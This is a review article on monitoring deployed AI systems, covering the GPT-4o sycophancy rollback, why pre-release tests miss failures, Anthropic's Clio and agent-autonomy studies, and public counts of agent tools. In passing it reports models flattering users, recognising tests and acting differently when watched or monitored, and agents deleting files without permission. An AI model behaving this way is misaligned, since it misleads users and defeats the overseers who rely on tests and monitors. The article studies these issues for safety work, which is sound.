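# Monitoring deployed AI systems to guide safety research and prepare for new capabilities

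## What monitoring of deployed AI is and what it is for

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after tests generally looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Once everyone had it, the model flattered people, fed their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

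Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after the system has gone into operation. The measurements may come from conversations and logs that an AI company holds, surveys, accident reports, or researchers who watch people working with the software. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before release by giving it questions or tasks, or by asking experts to attack it, and scoring the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes testing before release as the dominant approach in machine learning.

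The line between testing before deployment and monitoring after it is not sharp. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that measure, OpenAI's trial was already a small deployment. The trial didn't alert the company to the model's sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because OpenAI was looking at thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. A few of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The problem reached the public partly because no test before launch measured sycophancy, and partly because OpenAI misread the evidence it did have.

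### Why tests before release are not enough

The most familiar weakness of testing is narrow coverage, because a test finds only what its designers thought to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual tests may not cover all the uses that could trigger bad behaviour in a new model. Even small changes of wording can trigger it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense bypassed a model's safety training.

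Pre-deployment tests can also be too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 responses. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of catching it at least once, while a service that sends out 10 million responses a day will produce about 100 cases daily. If the test finds no harmful responses, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000 (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials), which is 300 times the rate in this example. Models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, as Rao and colleagues note, so one safe answer doesn't show that the model will always answer that prompt safely.

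The rule of thumb assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, but they often don't. Evaluators deliberately pick hard, severe or adversarial cases to find where a model fails. If a model fails on 20 of 100 such prompts, we can't infer how often it will fail for ordinary users, because that depends on how often they send similar prompts. Williams and colleagues still want hard cases used for stress-testing and for rare dangers, but they object to treating the results as forecasts.

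A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often than a year earlier, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Monitoring reduces the problem, since real conversations contain fewer signs of a test, but doesn't eliminate it. A deployed system might change its behaviour when it detects the monitor, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring.

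Even a very good test describes conditions only at the time someone ran it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that after release, data shift, users adapt to the system's outputs, and new uses appear. After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before. Flattery can do more damage in such advice than in help with a spreadsheet. Tools change too, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power and weaker tools than later users will. A system can therefore become more capable in use without anyone altering the model.

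Better testing could probably fix a fair amount of this. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. The researchers found these errors in an experiment, so the problem was the choice of benchmarks, and the report goes a little too far when it infers from the study that some harms surface only in deployment. The medical study that the report cites next is stronger evidence. Among more than 300,000 real interactions, it found some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

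For some harms, though, developers have to rely mostly on tests before release instead of waiting for use to reveal the problem. OpenAI could roll back a flattering chatbot in about a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use. Developers would also want to know before deployment whether a model helps people build weapons.

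### Three purposes

People monitor deployed AI for three purposes, often with the same data. The oldest is to keep a product working, by checking that the service stays up and that its answers don't get worse as conditions change. Software engineers did this long before modern AI, and Rao and colleagues date the spread of DevOps, a practice that builds such checks into the whole life of a program, to about 2008. Monitoring can also direct safety research, by showing which failures happen often, which do real damage and which nobody can yet explain. Finally, it can help people anticipate new capabilities and risks. For example, it may show that users are giving more freedom to agents (AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages), or that users have found uses no evaluator tried.

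Monitoring done to maintain a product can also inform safety research. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and when staff examined its verbal habits they found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit was harmless and trivial as a product problem, but it matters more for safety research because a reward applied in one setting had changed behaviour in others. The investigation also gave the company new tools for auditing its models. Timing matters too, since GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and the habit returned.

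Directing research and anticipating what comes next are the subject here. Product maintenance matters only where its records serve those two ends.

### From a proposal to a field

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for doing this systematically. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted governments to track both deployed systems and the development of new capabilities. One of their examples was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system after the audit. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Both were periodic exercises, and Whittlestone and Clark asked for a continuous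 stream of such results.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments use monitoring both to set research priorities and to get early warning. Governments could compare how many papers a field produces with how fast it advances on benchmarks. A field with many papers but little progress might need targeted funding, while one that is advancing quickly with little attention might be an opportunity. Governments could also track where developers were using large amounts of computing power, as an early sign of who would soon have highly capable systems. Whittlestone and Clark thought the plan was most likely to fail if the measurement office had no connection to the people making decisions.

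A footnote in the 2021 paper says that governments should look at what is commercially available and seek no more information from companies than an ordinary customer could expect. That advice is now outdated. In 2021 much of the evidence was public, in papers, benchmarks and products on sale, but once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, much of the evidence about use was on company servers.

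Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, start from that situation and list data that governments could request from companies. They sort the information into three kinds:

- Model integration and usage: which applications and industries run on which models, and how heavily. The companies that host models usually hold this.
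- Application usage: what people do with a given product, including which tools it can reach. Application developers usually hold this.
- Impacts and incidents: harms, near misses and wider social effects, which investigators find through reports, surveys and economic statistics.

Stein and colleagues mainly argue that monitoring should be "interconnected", meaning that it links the three kinds of information and ties them to specific remedies. Suppose job applicants complain that an AI screening tool rejected them because of their names. Application data would show how many CVs such tools handle, and integration data would show whether competing tools run on the same model. If they do, one biased model may be shutting the same people out everywhere, and a remedy aimed at a single employer will miss most of the harm. Stein and colleagues support their argument with evidence from other industries.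 The US drug regulator combines population data with individual doctors' observations, and can then change a warning label or take a drug off the market. Accident investigation has sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that collecting reports achieves little where nobody can act on them.

For AI, the three categories are still mostly unlinked. Ziosi and colleagues adopted them in 2026 and listed linking them as an open problem. Integration data are especially scarce, and researchers often have to piece them together from surveys, public registers and whatever companies choose to publish.

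The NIST report of March 2026 covers the same subject from the practitioners' side. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and expanded their reading to 87 papers. They report over 250 attendees, although their figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

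| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Reliable correct answers to compare against are scarce |
| Operations | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Operators know little about who their users are or what they intend |
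| Security | Does the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Many organisations do not watch for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people are immature |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but it depends on who attended three workshops. Their report records what practitioners find difficult, including organisational obstacles, but does not test whether any monitoring method works. The literature it covers also ends in June 2025, before much of the spread of agents.

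To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues cover only an AI system and the components around it, and exclude adoption, economic trends and the spread of models through society. Stein and colleagues put that information first. The narrower scope makes sense for an engineer looking after one product, but anyone trying to anticipate risks needs the wider one, because a failure that is minor when a thousand offices use a system can be serious when a million do.

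### Counts, rates and early signs

Interpreting evidence from use requires a few ideas from statistics, and one invented example illustrates most of them. A company runs an agent that manages people's files. In January it receives 40 reports of the agent deleting files without permission, and in June it receives 100. Each deletion is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or took an unauthorised action that could have caused harm.

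The count in June was two and a half times the count in January, but use grew fivefold, from 2 million sessions to 10 million. The number of sessions is the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred. Dividing the count by the exposure gives the rate, which fell from 2 reports per 100,000 sessions to 1. The higher count matters to whoever has to help the people who lost files, but judging whether the agent has become safer requires the rate.

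ChatGPT's goblin mentions illustrate the same point with real data. The "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of them, but OpenAI found that it accounted for only 2.5% of responses. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic, so the personality's share of mentions wasn't simply due to how many people used it.

The file agent's falling failure rate may still be misleading, because the company has counted only the deletions that users noticed and reported. Suppose users reported one in 5 deletions in January but, as the novelty wore off, only one in 20 by June. The true numbers would then be 200 and 2,000, and the true rates 10 and 20 per 100,000, so the agent's failure rate would have doubled while the reported rate halved. This is selection bias, in which the cases that reach the observer differ systematically from the cases that happen. At the NIST workshops,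 one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and another that mostly unhappy people answer pop-up surveys.

Drawing sessions at random removes that bias. A grader, either a person or another model, then labels whether each session shows the behaviour. Estimates from random samples are less reliable when failures are rare. If a sample of 50,000 June sessions contains 10 real deletions, the estimate is correct at 20 per 100,000, but chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 10 to 37. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 1,000 would add about 50 false alarms to those 10 real cases.

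Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, because the records alone don't determine it. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Both sides could support their claims with data. More broadly, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the data systems in hospitals, schools and water networks generate as a by-product of running can support a judgement about those systems only under conditions that somebody has to spell out.

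Capability is what a model can do when pressed, and propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. If testers push the file agent to get past a permission check and it succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, that rate measures capability, whereas the 20 deletions per 100,000 sessions measure propensity. Records of use are good evidence of propensity, but they are better at showing that a system has a capability than that it lacks one. One clear success proves that the system can do something, while a long absence may mean only that nobody asked.

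Everything so far describes failures that have already happened, but a leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the outcome of interest does. Suppose the share of sessions in which users let the file agent work without approving each step rose from 20% in February to 40% in April, and deletions climbed in May. The company might treat a later rise in that share as a warning. A single occurrence is weak evidence, however, so the company would want to see the pattern repeat before relying on it, or at least check that the extra deletions came from sessions without step-by-step approval.

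## Usage records held by AI companies

Measuring the file agent's true failure rate would require a random sample of its sessions, which usually only the company running the model can draw. The company's usage records include conversations, session times and tool calls (an agent's requests to run a program, open a file or send a message). *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles to having staff read these records: people tell chatbots private things and business secrets, some conversations are distressing to review, and millions of messages arrive every day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built the Clio tool so that a model could read the conversations while analysts saw only descriptions of large groups of them.

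### How Clio works

Suppose a tenant asks Claude to write to her landlord about damp in her flat. Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Code computes some facets, such as the number of messages. A model identifies others, such as the task the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out anything private. It might describe the tenant's task as "write a complaint to a landlord about repairs".

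Clio next turns each of these short answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, so nobody has to define categories such as landlord complaints beforehand. The algorithm picks a starting centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

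A model then reads a sample of conversations from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person with 500 similar chats can't make up a group alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. A model also checks the summaries and removes any that could still identify a person or a small organisation. Thousands of groups can remain, so Clio arranges them under broader headings. Analysts browse them on a map, where they can colour each group by another facet, such as how often Claude refused.

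To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, although conversations written to fit a category are probably tidier than real ones. It is much weaker evidence that a model can count misbehaviour as rare as the file agent's deletions. Price is not an obstacle, since a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each.

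Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. But it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents Signals, a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT use. To produce these statistics, OpenAI instead has a model assign each sampled message to fixed categories, then adds random noise to the counts before publishing any shares.

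In the first release, OpenAI added enough noise to satisfy a standard called differential privacy, with ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages in the period. Roughly, adding or deleting any one message could change the probability of a given published result by a factor of at most e² (about 7.4), with δ as a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee covers a single message, so it protects a person who sends thousands less. Because the categories are fixed, OpenAI can't discover a use that nobody anticipated.

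Clio is useful for safety work mainly because it can discover such uses. A single request for text that ranks well in search engines looks ordinary, but a large group of near-identical requests from different accounts stands out. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating this kind of spam. Its staff also used Clio to look for unexpected activity when they launched new features and before major world events. They compared Clio's groups with the output of their safety classifiers, which automatically flag harmful conversations, to find harmless topics that the classifiers flagged and harmful ones that they missed.

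Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but removes some of what safety researchers would most like to see. If six people find a dangerous new use for a model, Clio will either discard their conversations or put them in a larger group whose summary doesn't mention that use. Clio is therefore better suited to detecting common or coordinated behaviour than new behaviour when it first appears.

Anthropic has kept using the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, mostly to study the economy and the work of agents. In spring 2026, the company let three outside research groups run their own studies with it.

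### A study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the study most directly relevant to safety, combines two sources of data. The first is the company's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from it, covering thousands of customers, but could not reliably link one call to the next. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. However, those sessions come from a single product, and nearly all involve software.

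Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable too. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

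That rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during it. If better models had been the only cause, the curve should have jumped at each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and trying harder tasks while the product improved, and infers that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since users may switch to a new model gradually, which would smooth out any jump. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

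Users also changed how they supervised the agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

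This may be right, but the people at the two ends of the curve are probably different kinds of users. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how heavy users differ from casual ones, rather than how experience changes a person's behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

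Claude stopped itself more often than users stopped it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification, and warns that the counts don't show whether it stops at the right moments.

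The API data was broader and mostly reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that was about 8,000 actions in the sample. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before relying on it. Anthropic expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread to other fields.

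### Tails and newcomers

The median turn length alone would not have shown that Claude Code usage was changing. Suppose that 1 turn in 1,000 lasts 25 minutes, and that these turns grow to 50 minutes while all the others stay the same. The median doesn't change, and the mean rises by only 1.5 seconds. But if the service handles 10 million turns a day, 10,000 of them now run unattended for twice as long, which gives an agent that goes wrong twice as long to do damage before the user looks.

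The longest turns may also be an early sign of what ordinary users will do later, if they copy the most ambitious ones. The Claude Code figures don't establish that, because the length of most turns hadn't changed by February. And because Anthropic measured elapsed time, a slow computer can lengthen a turn without any increase in autonomy. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Before treating an increase in the longest turns as a warning, a company should check what the agents were doing during those 45 minutes.

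After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic points out that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. An influx of newcomers can hide a trend. Suppose newcomers use automatic approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, and each group accounts for half the sessions, so the overall rate is 30%. If both groups become more trusting and their rates rise to 22% and 44%, but newcomers grow to three quarters of sessions, the overall rate falls to 27.5%. A company that tracked only the overall rate would think its users had become more cautious.

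According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026), OpenAI found that after six months on ChatGPT people send about 50% more messages a day and try twice as many kinds of task. A surge of new accounts would therefore lower average activity even if no existing user did less. Following the same people over time, or comparing people at the same stage of use, avoids this problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Microsoft researchers followed the same users of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to the company's search engine, and reported only figures that combine more than 200 users.

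### Other large studies of use

OpenAI and Anthropic both find that people increasingly use their consumer chatbots for personal purposes. In the Signals data, the work-related share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). Anthropic publishes a series of reports on what people do with Claude, called the Economic Index. Personal use of its chatbot rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, 2026). Use also became more varied, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%.

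A lower share of work use in these records does not establish that people are using AI less for work. Work may have moved to products outside the samples, or personal use may have grown faster. Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and The Decoder reports that coding was moving from Claude's chatbot to the API. The two companies' findings agree, but both samples could be missing the same kinds of work use.

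Leaving business customers out of usage studies matters for safety because they delegate more to AI than consumers do. In September 2025 Anthropic found that in 77% of business use through its API, the customer handed over a task with little further input, compared with about half of use on its consumer chatbot. The Clio paper's survey of a million conversations excluded business customers. An estimate of how much freedom people give AI would probably be too low if it relied on consumer chats alone.

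People let the same model decide more for itself in some products than in others. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, a product for general office tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that ran on Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. A company that tests a model in a chat window before release may therefore learn little about how people will supervise it in a different product.

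In a follow-up study, Anthropic (2026) found the same shift towards delegation over a longer period, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and people increasingly had the agent deploy and run code, analyse data and write documents. This adds a second measure of delegation to the turn durations, but both studies cover the same Anthropic product.

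Timing can distort a sample too. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used data from a single week, and the week used for the March 2026 edition coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the June edition, Anthropic switched to daily sampling. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A company that compared one week in April with one in May could easily mistake the effect of the deadline for a trend.

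Two studies of the same product can disagree even when they use the same classifier. In 2025 OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which found that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in the year after July 2024. Signals gives its classifier the same instructions, but Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reported that it shows a rise from only 16.7% to 18.3% over almost the same period. OpenAI has not explained the difference. The 2025 study took one message from each conversation, while Signals samples messages, so long conversations may count for more. Sampling alone can't explain the difference unless something else changed, because Signals gives the higher figure at the start of the period and the lower one at the end. The final gap of almost six points is larger than many of the trends cited from such data.

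Usage shares are also a poor guide to importance. In November 2026 Anthropic released a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideas and data gathering above data analysis in importance to results. If an AI system occasionally suggested a decisive experiment, those suggestions would barely change the usage shares.

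Some findings point to tasks where failures may go unnoticed. OpenAI analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages and found that 43.5% of job-specific requests involved a profession other than the user's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs*. People who ask ChatGPT to review a contract because they aren't lawyers will struggle to spot its mistakes, and so won't report them. Safety researchers could test models on these tasks and have lawyers check the answers.

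### Weak points in the records

Nearly all these numbers depend on labels that a model assigned. In Anthropic's studies the model is Claude, so if Claude fails to recognise a kind of action as risky, it may both take the action and rate it as safe. This is hard to check because privacy rules prevent staff from inspecting the underlying API data by hand. Anthropic validated some labels against internal data and found that Claude was nearly always correct when it labelled an action as having no human involvement, but sometimes labelled human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. That is a little too strong, because a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

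Some labels are more reliable than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, studied chat histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. It measured agreement on the labels of 194 conversations using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters, but only 0.55 for whether the user was asking for information, having the model do something or expressing a feeling. In the Nigerian sample, kappa for this second set of categories was 0.44. Small changes in these categories are therefore not very reliable.

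Studying tool calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Opening a customer list is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that emails the list to a stranger has leaked it. Rates per action can also make a session look safer than it is. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The true share of such sessions is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking the calls in each session. Its sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that edit files repeatedly.

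Anthropic can't always tell real use from tests. Its clearest example of a risky group of usage records involved hidden code for stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use. That group averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy on ten-point scales. The company believes many of its riskiest groups consist of security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. Counting tests as real use would exaggerate the danger, but filtering out everything that resembles a test would let attackers avoid detection by making their activity look like one.

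The companies also choose which questions to ask, which answers to publish and how to present them. Anthropic concedes that AI labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and the Clio paper mentions competitive pressure to keep usage data private. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents ChatGPT as moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT perform a task at work as outside it, but this doesn't show a change over time. The overall share of such requests could even have fallen, since the share of messages that are work-related has been falling. Readers can check this in OpenAI's published tables, but they can't check how the messages were labeled, because the messages stay on the company's servers.

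## What outsiders can learn from public tools and users' posts

People outside the AI companies can't sample private conversations, but some traces of AI use are public. Developers publish the tools that agents use to work with other software, which show what agents could do. Users also post screenshots of some of the alarming things models do. In 2026, researchers studied both the tools and the posts on a large scale without needing any company's permission.

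### Counting the tools that agents use

A language model can draft an email by itself, but it needs a tool to send one. Since November 2024, many developers have connected models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares to a universal plug. An MCP server is a small program that gives agents a set of tools for using an outside service, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. A calendar server might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them. Any agent that supports the protocol can use the same server.

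Developers put many of these servers on public sites, where anyone can count them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools. Stein, a researcher at the institute who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for interconnected monitoring, began with 73,338 possible servers. They came from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers.

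A Claude model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools fetch or read information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The model also classified each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A server that only sends cryptocurrency is narrow-purpose, while one that controls a computer's mouse is general-purpose, because an agent can use it to do almost anything a person at the screen could.

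To find out what work the tools support, Stein matched them to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 tasks. That list is too long for a model to read at once, so Claude picked one of 12 broad areas, then one of about 33 groups within it, then one of about 47 tasks within the group. O*NET also surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation, and Stein used the answers to estimate the stakes. The scores describe occupations, but a tool may support only a minor part of a job. The medical tools in the data, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

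Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning checked Claude's labels by each classifying 100 items without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, with a kappa of 0.7. The six who judged whether servers were narrow or general agreed with Claude only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. Stein's findings about action tools are therefore more reliable than those about general-purpose tools.

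A published tool may have no users, so Stein used downloads as a proxy for use. NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software, had monthly download figures for 3,854 servers. These figures don't show what agents did after installation. Someone may install a server once and have an agent call it thousands of times, or reinstall it on every new virtual machine and hardly use it. The figures also exclude servers that run remotely or come built into a chatbot. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

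### A shift from reading to acting

Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of published tools, and servers for this work received 90% of downloads. Tools for business, finance and customer service made up 18% of tools, but their servers received only 5% of downloads. The 90% figure probably overstates software's share of all agent use, since the people who install packages from NPM and PyPI are mostly programmers. On Smithery, which also records use of remotely hosted servers, IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses. In Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half.

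Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Connectors to particular programs drove the early growth, and tools that operate a browser or a whole computer drove much of the later growth. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved some ability to act. The growth of general-purpose tools matters for safety because an agent that controls a browser can reach any site its user can, while an agent that books a meeting through a calendar's own interface can do only what that interface allows.

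The direction of the shift is plausible, but its size depends on how Stein calculated it. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose developers install two servers 1,000 times each, a browser server with 20 action tools and a search server with one perception tool. The calculation would record 20,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 of perception tools, even if agents searched far more often than they clicked. Just 13 servers also account for 79% of downloads from NPM, so one popular server with many tools can change the overall share. Among tools from registered companies, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%, but those companies' servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

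AI systems also increasingly help write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces in each project's history, such as the signature lines that coding agents add automatically, the agents' configuration files and contributions from known bot accounts. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Stein tracks this because, if agents write tools for other agents, human effort no longer limits how quickly the range of possible actions grows.

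A server counts as AI-assisted if it has a single trace of AI use, so the data don't show agents doing this on their own. The method also misses code copied from a chatbot, which leaves no trace. A developer who switched from a chatbot to a coding agent would therefore seem to have started using AI. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% probably comes from such switches.

### Public tools as early signs

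On 5 December 2024, a developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub. Anthropic added a built-in Google Calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Anyone watching GitHub could have anticipated the feature four to eight months before most users had it. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version.

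These examples show that public tools can precede mainstream products, but not how often they do. Stein chose them knowing what happened next, and most of the 177,000 tools will probably never reach a mainstream product. A fair test would be to pick the most promising tools in advance, perhaps by downloads, and count how many of them the large companies had adopted a year later.

As part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, Stein tried the method with the UK's financial authorities to look for early signs of agents making payments. Claude sorted payment servers by what an agent could do with them: view payments, create a payment request, pay through a company such as PayPal, or move money directly. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken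 transfer may be impossible to reverse. Stein suggests that regulators use such trends to decide which firms to interview and which usage data to request.

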